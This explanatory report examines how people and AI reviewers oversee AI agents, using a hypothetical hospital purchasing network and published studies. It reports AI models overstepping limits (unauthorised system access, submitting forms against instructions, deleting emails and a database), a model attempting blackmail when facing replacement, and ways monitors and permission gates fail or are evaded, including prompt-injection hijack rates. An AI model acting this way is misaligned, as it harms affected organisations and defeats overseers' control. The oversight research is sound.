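Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and then stopped the automated testing. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, it told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic could have stopped the tests on any of those 72 days if it had known about the tip. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, it had causal power but lacked epistemic access. The police website's spam filter limited the harm, but a hospital can't rely on its suppliers to discard a mistaken order.

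In a different evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times anyway, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. The model had received the instruction, but whether it stopped depended only on its own reading of the page. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

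More serious incidents also took months to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incident it found had happened about three months before.

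That review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set with internet access. When Anthropic searched that set in August, it found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic stopped the tests within a day of learning about the problem, so earlier detection would have helped much more than a faster shutdown.

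Even a person who is watching an agent may be too late to stop it. Reid and colleagues mention an alignment director at Meta who watched an OpenClaw agent delete all her emails, and a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database in 2025. Software can delete a great deal before anyone reacts, so a delay before deletion, or a backup that the agent can't reach, would probably have helped more than a faster stop button. Nobody knows how often people intervene too late because, as Reid and colleagues point out, mostly dramatic failures become public, and companies seldom share the subtler ones they find internally.

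### Training models to accept shutdown

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They may not widen their own access, hide traces of their actions from human auditors, or keep working after their authorisation expires. A model must fail a task if it can complete it only by breaking a rule in the code, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

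The requirement responds to a real concern. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) reported that an Anthropic model facing replacement sometimes attempted blackmail in a 2025 test. Anthropic has since made substantial progress against such behaviour.

Microsoft hasn't used the code to train its current models and plans to revise it before it guides development from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company calls the code a "north star" and acknowledges that written objectives can't ensure that a model behaves as intended, especially in new situations. In its consultation, Microsoft also asks how scenarios with several agents affect the code, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

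Even the most obedient subagent will keep working until it receives the stop order. The hospital's network may also include models from companies with different rules. Training a model to accept shutdown reduces the risk that it will resist, but the hospital still needs permissions that it can cancel without the model's cooperation.

### When overrides conflict

Suppose a hospital pharmacist tells the buying agent to get a substitute drug today, but the finance office has paused all payments to the drug's supplier. Microsoft's draft puts its own code first, then the policies of the organisation that operates the model, then the user's instructions. This ranking wouldn't settle whose instruction the agent should follow, because the pharmacist and the finance office both act for the hospital.

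As a starting point, the stop should stand until a named third person, such as the duty manager, has decided. Letting the most recent order win would encourage each side to keep repeating its own. A patient may need the drug before the manager answers, so the hospital could decide in advance that a pharmacist's order for an urgent drug overrides a payment pause up to a certain amount, with finance checking afterwards.

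When two companies dispute a deal their agents made, neither company's manager can settle it. Reid and colleagues recommend that the contract name arbitrators, state what counts as evidence and set cancellation periods for high-value commitments. Otherwise, each side may insist that its own agent acted correctly, and nobody reverses the deal.

An agent with a high trust score may also propose an action that a reviewer rejects. The score describes the agent's past work on average, whereas the reviewer is judging one action. Suppose 0.5% of the agent's actions are harmful, and a careful reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful ones and 3% of the harmless ones. Then

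chance that a rejected action is harmful = (0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.03) ≈ 13%

So about 87% of this reviewer's rejections are mistaken. Whether to let a rejection stand also depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If refusing a harmless payment costs 200 euros, letting the rejection stand is cheaper whenever a harmful payment would lose more than about 1,300 euros. For smaller payments, the hospital could ask a second reviewer. The agent's score shouldn't cancel the rejection, because the reviewer then couldn't stop an agent that had built up a good record in order to steal, even after catching it. A high score could still count in deciding what happens next, since one rejection is little reason to pause an agent that is usually right.

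People also misuse overrides. Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes overrule accurate and fair results because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Sterz and colleagues also imagine a racist university admissions overseer who changes the results when the software ranks people of colour highly. In the hospital, a reviewer with a friend at one supplier could reject rival suppliers' orders one at a time, giving a plausible reason for each.

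The hospital needs to record who made each override and why, in a log that person can't edit. An auditor from another office needs to compare overrides across suppliers, since this might reveal misuse that a single rejection would not. Suppliers and colleagues also need a way to appeal. An override that releases a blocked payment or loosens a limit deserves more suspicion than one that stops something, so it seems sensible to require a second person's approval for it.

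### Should any authorised person be able to stop an agent at once?

The main argument for letting the storeroom clerk override the network without permission is speed. The clerk may be the only person who knows that something is wrong, and the agents keep acting while the clerk asks for permission. The person who must give permission may also have approved the order, and could be reluctant to admit a mistake.

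But giving more people a stop button also leads to more needless stops. Some will come from misunderstandings and a few from malice. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the hospital would need to steal only one of many logins. Halting purchases can also harm patients.

How sure a person should be depends on what they are stopping. If q is the chance that the alarm is justified, S the cost of a needless stop and H the loss that a justified one prevents, stopping is worthwhile when

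q > S / (S + H)

Suppose pausing the payment agent for ten minutes costs 100 euros if nothing is wrong and saves 18,000 euros if there is a theft. The clerk should then pause it even if the chance of theft is only 1%. If stopping the whole network for a day costs 50,000 euros when the alarm is false and saves a net 200,000 euros when it is right, the alarm should be at least 20% likely to be right before anyone stops the network.

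The number of people who can override the network also matters. If 200 staff can pause the payment agent and each does so needlessly once every two years, the hospital will have 100 needless pauses a year. Together these would cost 10,000 euros, which is less than the loss from one such theft. If the same 200 people could stop the whole network and did so needlessly just as often, the cost would be five million euros a year.

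On these invented figures, the hospital should let any trained member of staff pause a single agent at once. Only a few people should be able to stop the whole network, and at least one of them should always be on duty. Restarting can wait until a second person has looked into the reason for the stop. The hospital should also accept that most pauses will be needless, because a clerk reprimanded for one will hesitate to pause an agent again.

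## Can human review be designed so that it stays a real check?

A reviewer who has the power to refuse, pause and reverse orders can still approve a forged invoice without reading it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi compile an inventory of measures against this, mostly from research on older machines and decision aids. Theirs is a position paper, so it argues for the measures without testing them, and researchers have tried few of them on people who oversee AI agents:

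| Measure | How it should help | Published tests with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's | None known |
| Questions at risky moments | Reviewers have to think about an approval before giving it | Only on plans for AI-written text |
| Reviewing related actions together | Reviewers see the whole piece of work | On plans, with mixed results |
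| Random audits | A second person finds what the first one missed | None known |
| Planted errors | Missed errors reveal that attention has slipped | As a way to measure reviewers, not as a lasting remedy |
| Tracking review time | Hurried reviews stand out | In one small coding study |
| Rotation and breaks | Reviewers stop before they tire | None known |
| Practice without AI | Reviewers keep the skills that checking requires | None known |
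| Separate roles | Reviewers gain nothing by approving | None known |

### Reviewing a plan instead of single actions

A plan lets a reviewer judge dozens of actions at once, before any of them happens, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people oversee agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people worked from a plan. But people were not correspondingly better at stopping the problematic actions that did occur, partly because they didn't always recognise when their judgment was needed.

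A larger experiment gives less reason for optimism. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as making bank transactions. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, correct the agent while it worked, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws. At most 27% of participants in any group judged a flawed plan correctly, because most trusted it. Editing slightly improved the worst plan but made the three good ones worse, so average quality fell from 3.8 to about 3.65 out of 5. Taking part in the planning also increased mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

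In one task the plan was correct, but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could intervene during the work, 22 to 23% of attempts ended correctly, compared with 3 to 6% when they couldn't. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later action. The hospital's plan to buy gloves and pay the supplier would read the same whether the money went to the supplier's account or a thief's. Approving the plan could replace approving the routine steps, but a payment to a new account would still need its own check.

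### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

The hospital's software could hide the buying agent's figure until the reviewer has entered how many boxes the ward needs. If the reviewer types 40 and the agent's figure is 400, the gap is hard to miss. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's suggestion.

The most influential experiment on cognitive forcing used a simulated nutrition aid, not an agent. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The aid identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or decide first and then revise their answer. The results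 for questions where the aid was wrong were:

| | No aid | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Accuracy over all questions was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), because the aid was usually right. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than simply waiting.

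The benefit also seems to depend on the person. When the aid was wrong, participants who enjoy demanding thought found the best replacement more often with forcing (11%) than without it (2%), but for the others the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy such thinking.

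Judging first also takes time. If it adds a minute to each two-minute check, the hospital's two reviewers can handle 40 cases an hour instead of 60. And it works only for questions that a person can answer independently. A pharmacist can estimate how much of a drug a ward uses, but nobody can estimate a supplier's account number. For a payment, the reviewer can instead look up the number on file before opening the invoice.

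### When explanations make things worse

According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations meant to help a reviewer can increase agreement with an AI's recommendation even when the recommendation is wrong. It cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. By that standard, "the ward is nearly out of gloves" is a poor explanation if the reviewer has to search three systems to confirm it. A link to the current stock count would make it easy to check.

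*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* provides similar evidence from agents. Researchers summarised an agent's finished work in three ways and asked 12 people whether its answers were correct. People found the most errors with a summary built around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. In a test with another 12 people, those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right when they used an interface built from these lessons.

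These groups are too small for precise estimates, but the mistake is easy to imagine in the hospital. The buying agent may have checked the stock, compared three suppliers and chosen the cheapest. A flowchart of those steps would look sensible even if the stock figure, and therefore the order, was wrong.

### Extra friction for risky cases

Software can ask the reviewer a question when the stakes are high, rather than slow every approval. Before a payment to a new account, it might ask the clerk, "What confirms that the supplier changed banks?" Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call such questions reasoning probes. They also suggest action gating, which requires an explicit check before a consequential step and may offer several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject.

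Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the effect of asking people questions about AI plans. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

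People who were asked to examine assumptions judged the work more accurately than those asked "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the people asked about assumptions did worse than those who got no questions. That analysis also reversed the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in one of the two analyses. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, which suggests that reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which questions work.

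It is also unclear when to ask these questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rates the evidence for cognitive forcing as strong, citing the nutrition experiment. But its advice to add friction when programmers are working fast relies on a study of 20 programmers who used code suggestions, and it notes that nobody has tested whether the finding applies to code written by autonomous agents. In the hospital, fixed rules could at least limit the questions to actions with large or permanent effects.

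### Random audits

In a random audit, a second person rechecks a sample of finished decisions. Because the sample is random, reviewers and agents can't predict which decisions will be rechecked. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats auditing after the fact as one of three main oversight practices, alongside monitoring in real time and steering the agent. An audit comes too late to prevent a mistake, but it doesn't depend on whether the first reviewer was alert.

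Auditors need evidence that the agent didn't produce. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, one participant asked for extra items with a pizza order. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The hospital's auditor should likewise compare the payment agent's log with the bank statement.

Audits of rare errors require large samples. Suppose 0.5% of the orders that reach the hospital's reviewers are harmful. If the reviewers catch 90% of these, about 0.05% of approved orders are harmful. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the share rises to about 0.43%. An auditor who spends nearly seven hours rechecking 200 random approvals will find nothing wrong 90% of the time when the reviewers are careful and 42% of the time when they are careless, so a clean audit of this size is weak evidence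 of good review. Auditors would use their time better by checking large payments more often, as long as smaller ones keep some chance of selection.

### Planted errors

Planted errors give more information per hour because the hospital already knows which orders are wrong. Its software could copy a real old invoice, change the account number and put it in the clerk's queue. If the clerk approved it, the software would cancel the payment and immediately show the clerk the mistake. It would also have to keep the fake invoice out of the stock records and the payment agent's trust score, which would otherwise drop because of an error the agent didn't make.

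For years, airport systems have projected images of bombs, guns or knives onto some X-rays of real luggage, partly because real threats are so rare that screeners stop expecting them. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require these images, and employers also use the results to identify weak screeners.

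There is good evidence that scores on planted images reflect screeners' ability to detect real prohibited items. In a study listed by CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security, Buser, Schwaninger, Rehor and Sterchi (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. About 100 images were enough for a fairly reliable score, provided the images weren't too easy. The scores also predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

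The figure of 100 planted errors may not be right for a hospital, because screeners look for objects in pictures, whereas the hospital's clerk has to notice that an ordinary-looking number is wrong. It still gives a rough idea of the time involved. At one planted error an hour, a reviewer takes about two and a half weeks of full-time work to reach 100. In the queue model used earlier, adding two planted errors an hour, one per reviewer, to the 54 genuine cases raises the average time to an answer from 10 minutes to 15.

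Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues found visible artifacts in 24% of a sample of planted airport images. If a quarter of the hospital's planted invoices look fake, reviewers who catch all of those but only 40% of the rest will score 55%. Invoices based on the hospital's own past mistakes would probably be harder to recognise as fakes.

*Looks Fine to Me* comes closest to testing whether planted errors can improve human oversight of agents. After their first three coding tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 27.8% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51.4% after it. They checked beyond the required tests equally often in both rounds, but in the second round they were more likely to recognise the defect. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The experiment also can't show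 whether the benefit would last for months.

### Rotation, practice and separate roles

Rotation moves reviewers to other work before their attention fades. A CASRA newsletter (2018) describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, first by 2% and then faster. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU allows screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over longer periods.

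If the hospital copied the 20-minute limit and gave reviewers equally long stretches of other work, it would need four trained people to keep two reviewing. Each handover also takes time, because the new reviewer has to learn what is still pending. Anthropic's testers did worse as their sessions went on, so rotation might help people who oversee agents, though a break may not stop them from clicking "yes" out of habit.

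Regular practice without AI could keep reviewers from gradually losing their skills. The hospital might have its pharmacists order for one ward by hand each week, so that they keep a sense of normal quantities. If half a day a week is enough, this takes 10% of their working time. Detection fell among doctors who had grown used to AI during colonoscopies, which is a reason to try this, but that study didn't test whether practice prevents the decline. The hospital could also compare the pharmacists' orders with the agent's orders for similar wards and investigate any large differences.

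Separating roles changes reviewers' incentives rather than the information they see. A ward manager who needs the gloves today has a reason to overlook a suspicious price, as does a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on how many orders the agents complete. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would give the review to someone with no stake in approval and remove targets that reward output. But the person with the least to gain may also know the least about the order, and a finance clerk who never deals with the consequences of late deliveries may refuse too many orders. Separation is also impossible for a programmer who works alone with a coding agent, because the user and the overseer are the same person.

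### Measuring a checkpoint

To judge how well a checkpoint works, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how many problems people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how much mental effort it requires, and how well things recover afterwards. Having an approval button proves none of this. For the first of these, planted errors provide a direct estimate of reviewer reliability:

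estimated r = planted errors caught / planted errors shown

If the hospital's reviewers catch 3 of 20, the estimate is 15%. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the estimate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 3 of 20 harmful orders in a test, their estimated catch rate is 15%, with an interval of about 5% to 36%. That range is too wide for the hospital to tell whether a new screen has doubled the rate. If they caught 30 of 200, the estimate would still be 15%, but the interval would narrow to about 11% to 21%.

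Even then, the result applies only to errors like the planted ones. *Looks Fine to Me* found that some errors are much easier to spot than others, so a manager could improve the score by planting easier ones. The hospital should keep the mix of planted errors the same from month to month and report results separately for account changes, wrong quantities and other types of error.

The hospital could also count how often reviewers change a proposal, since those who always click "yes" may not be reading the proposals. But changes can also make a proposal worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans did so at least once, and the plans got worse on average, so an auditor would have to check a sample of the changes and record whether each one helped.

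Review time is more useful when the hospital compares it with the difficulty of the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complex. A 10-second review may be fine for a repeat order of bandages but not for a new contract. The hospital should also expect good reviewers to look idle at times. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who fixed a hidden defect had spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Keystroke counts and mouse movement made no difference.

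Self-reports may help if the software compares each reviewer's answers only with their own usual ones. Sixteen participants in that study fixed one hidden defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. Heart-rate and breathing measurements from a watch were as poor a guide as people's confidence.

All of these measures involve monitoring people at work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that employers could reuse the data to rate staff. Reviewers who expect to lose their jobs over a bad score have a reason to warn each other about planted errors.

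### Why a rejection target would mislead

Requiring reviewers to reject a minimum share of orders would not reliably prevent rubber-stamping, and it could force careful reviewers to reject good orders. If five of 1,000 orders are harmful and the minimum is 3%, a perfect reviewer would have to reject 25 good orders to reach 30 rejections. At 200 euros per needless rejection, that would cost 5,000 euros. A careless reviewer could meet the same target by rejecting 30 orders at random, which would usually catch none of the harmful ones.

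The target also gets worse as the agents improve. If only one order in 1,000 is harmful, even a perfect reviewer has to reject 29 good ones to meet a 3% target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Planted errors can help show whether a falling rejection rate comes from careless reviewers or better agents.

A target for catching planted errors has a similar loophole, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches all of them. So the hospital should also include orders it knows are good and count how many the reviewer rejects. It could use both numbers to decide when a reviewer needs a break or more training, without tying pay to either.

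### When people switch the checks off

The main practical objection to friction is that people will avoid it. In the nutrition experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked the system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that following an agent too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

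Data from Anthropic suggest that many people avoid review. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had bypassed the checks at least once or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. The share of command-line users who had written rules to let some commands run without approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

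These figures don't prove that friction was the cause. Some people may bypass checks only in a disposable test environment, where a mistake does little harm, and a single click was enough to count someone toward the 62%. Nobody randomly gave some users more prompts to see whether they switched off more checks. Still, Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, reportedly replaced the prompts because they were pushing engineers toward bypassing permission checks entirely.

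If b is the share of harmful actions that skip review because someone has switched it off, then

share of harmful actions caught = (1 − b) × r

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the harmful actions they see, and a quarter of harmful actions skip review. The checkpoint then catches 30% of all harmful actions. If a new set of questions helps reviewers catch 60% of what they see, but annoys so many people into turning the checks off that half of harmful actions skip review, the checkpoint still catches 30%. Everyone who kept the checks on spends more time without catching more harmful actions overall. An experiment that required all participants to answer the questions would have shown a large improvement.

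An organisation can prevent some of this by preventing reviewers from turning the checks off. Anthropic lets administrators set a permission mode for everyone, and the hospital's payment system can refuse any unapproved transfer to a new account. Reviewers could then no longer skip the question about the supplier's bank, but they could still type "checked" without checking. The hospital could test for this by planting a false invoice.

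## Can AI reviewers take the place of human ones?

An automated approver is software that answers approval requests in a person's place, usually with a language model making the harder decisions. The hospital can test it with a false invoice, just as it can test a clerk. The software can read every order and doesn't get bored, so the hospital might wonder whether it still needs people at its approval gates.

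### How auto mode decides

The best-documented automated approver is Claude Code's auto mode, which current versions use by default on every plan. Fixed rules deal with routine actions first. They allow file reads, which change nothing, and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later. The user's own rules also apply, except any broad enough to permit almost every command.

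Most of what remains goes to the reviewing model, which first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is "block", the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. When it refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal and usually looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In March 2026, a run with no user to ask ended at either limit. In such a run, the agent now keeps working without carrying out the refused action, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*.

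Anthropic published error rates for both steps in March. It used 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, meaning it tried to do something harmful that went beyond what the user had authorised. The last two columns apply the rates to the hospital's 1,000 actions an hour, 5 of them harmful:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Harmless actions blocked per hour | Harmful actions missed per hour |
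|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 85 | 0.3 |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 4 | 0.9 |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the filter had stopped. With both steps, the hospital would see about eight refusals an hour, half of them correct. Its two reviewers could look into all eight in a combined 16 minutes. These rates come from coding, so they may not hold for purchasing.

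The 17% is also uncertain, because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions and its Wilson interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Auto mode did much worse on a harder test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used 128 requests that deliberately left the limits of the task unclear, and auto mode missed 81% of the overreaching actions. Anthropic's figure was 17%, but they attribute the gap to the different workload and don't think the results contradict each other. A buyer would need to know whether its own staff tend to write requests this unclear.

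### OpenAI's version

OpenAI added a similar reviewer to Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits the files and networks it can reach. The reviewer judges only requests to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would previously have interrupted a person, but the reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three.

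An approval rate of 99% would look like rubber-stamping in a human reviewer. But in a separate test the software refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach, which is evidence that it does check. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 83% of cases that Anthropic's auto mode caught, because Anthropic's cases were real. Auto mode caught about 94% of invented attempts to leak data.

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products on 72 scenarios in which hidden text is meant to hijack the agent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with its reviewer. But without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% on average for Claude and 19.03% for Codex. Most of the difference between the products therefore came from the agents, and OpenAI's reviewer had far more attacks to stop. OpenAI has since released a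 new version of its reviewer.

### The August results

In Anthropic's August study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers blocked 13.6%. Both judged the same commands, so the comparison is fair for that set. Auto mode's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either refused in the study.

Anthropic also compared flagged sessions from real work. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

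Users chose which mode to use rather than being assigned one at random. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, which would make it look safer than it is, or they may have given their agents longer and riskier tasks, which would make it look less safe than it is. The data also came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use it.

Another problem is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode but 2,625 in auto mode, perhaps because refused commands also attract flags, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions.

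The model that graded the sessions may also misjudge consent the same way the reviewing model does. It would then record some of auto mode's mistakes as things the user wanted. A better study would randomly assign willing users to a mode and have people check a sample of all their sessions, flagged or not.

### What a person adds to the machine

Anthropic's head-to-head figures show how often the testers caught what auto mode missed:

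| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either of them could stop a command, a dangerous one would get through only when both missed it:

combined miss rate = machine's miss rate × (1 − person's catch rate on what the machine missed)

which is 116/1,053 × (1 − 6/116) = 110/1,053, or 10.4%. Auto mode alone missed 11.0%, so adding a person who answered every prompt would have stopped six more commands in 1,053 sessions.

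If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands it missed. They refused 6 (5%), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands the software missed were apparently harder for people too, so a hospital that multiplied the two overall miss rates would overestimate the protection it got from having both.

Nobody has measured how many of those 116 commands an expert would have caught. An expert who caught half of them would have reduced the combined miss rate to 5.5%, half the rate for auto mode alone. Someone reviewing their own project also knows which files matter and what they meant to ask for, which probably helps most with the ambiguous cases the study left out. But an expert who knows that software has already checked a command may look at it less closely.

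Expertise doesn't guarantee attention, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the agent read a harmless file, but the survey gives little reason to assume that developers who review code carefully also take care when approving actions.

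Anthropic itself doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that someone who already checks every action carefully would arguably be worse off using auto mode, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Moving people to rules and audits

These results favour letting software approve routine actions and giving people other work. An AI reviewer with auto mode's error rates could check all 1,000 of the hospital's actions in an hour. The two human reviewers would need 16 of their combined 120 minutes to handle its refusals, and would have 104 left for auditing, planting errors and improving the rules.

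Rules let people decide in advance which actions the software may never approve alone. In auto mode, a user can write an "ask" rule that brings back the prompt for a certain kind of action, or a "deny" rule that blocks it in every mode. The hospital could use an equivalent of the "ask" rule for payments to new accounts, so that the clerk still sees each one. Such limits belong in a rule rather than in a conversation with the agent, because auto mode follows an instruction such as "wait until I review this" but can lose it when the software shortens a long conversation.

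Many developers seem to want this kind of control. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A permission prompt alone gives an agent none of these properties.

Without an AI reviewer, there would often be no review at all. Even a reviewer that misses 17% of overreaching actions would be a large improvement for the quarter of Claude Code sessions that started with permission checks bypassed. But using it to replace a pharmacist who reads every order for a dangerous drug could make oversight worse.

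### Reviewers with the same blind spots

One objection is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both run on the same model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that language models judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of a malicious instruction.

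The bias depends mostly on how the software presents the action. It was much weaker when the model judged the action in a fresh conversation, and telling the model that it had written the code didn't by itself bring the bias back. Auto mode and Codex both send the action to a separate reviewer, which should avoid much of the bias.

Reviewing in a fresh conversation doesn't help if the agent and the reviewer both rely on the same forged invoice. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested AI reviewers on payments and found that those reading the same source tended to approve the same frauds. He recommends giving reviewers different evidence and counting sources instead of votes. A rule that required approvals based on at least two sources was as safe as the best vote-counting rule, but blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. The two-source rule withstood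 every attack in the study only after Zanolini added ordinary software that compares fields such as account numbers.

In the hospital, one model could read the invoice and another the supplier's file, while a simple program compared the account numbers. Adding reviewers without planning what each one checks can do more harm than good. In an experiment in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the best of three models wrongly approved only one of 1,215 permission requests. Requiring a second model to agree prevented that approval but also blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first model had allowed.

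### What did the user agree to?

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, if the hospital director tells the planning agent to "get the wards ready for the holidays", an AI reviewer could read that as permission to triple every order, but only the director knows whether it was.

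*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI judges that assess agents' work afterwards. It reports that people agreed with such a judge in 97% of a sample of decisions about authorisation, but that a judge may treat an action as permitted where a person would read the permission more narrowly.

Clearer permissions remove much of the difficulty of reviewing. Jing and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the same action was allowed or forbidden depending on the permission. Two of the eight AI reviewers they tested judged all 160 test cases correctly, but another allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. The three human experts who labelled the scenarios disagreed on 14 of 200 cases, so some of the permissions were themselves ambiguous.

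Auto mode now requires an approval to specify both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and each approval normally applies only once. By that standard, "you can pay the supplier" wouldn't authorize the hospital's 18,000-euro payment, but "pay this invoice to the new account" might. The person giving the instruction has more work to do, because they have to foresee which details matter.

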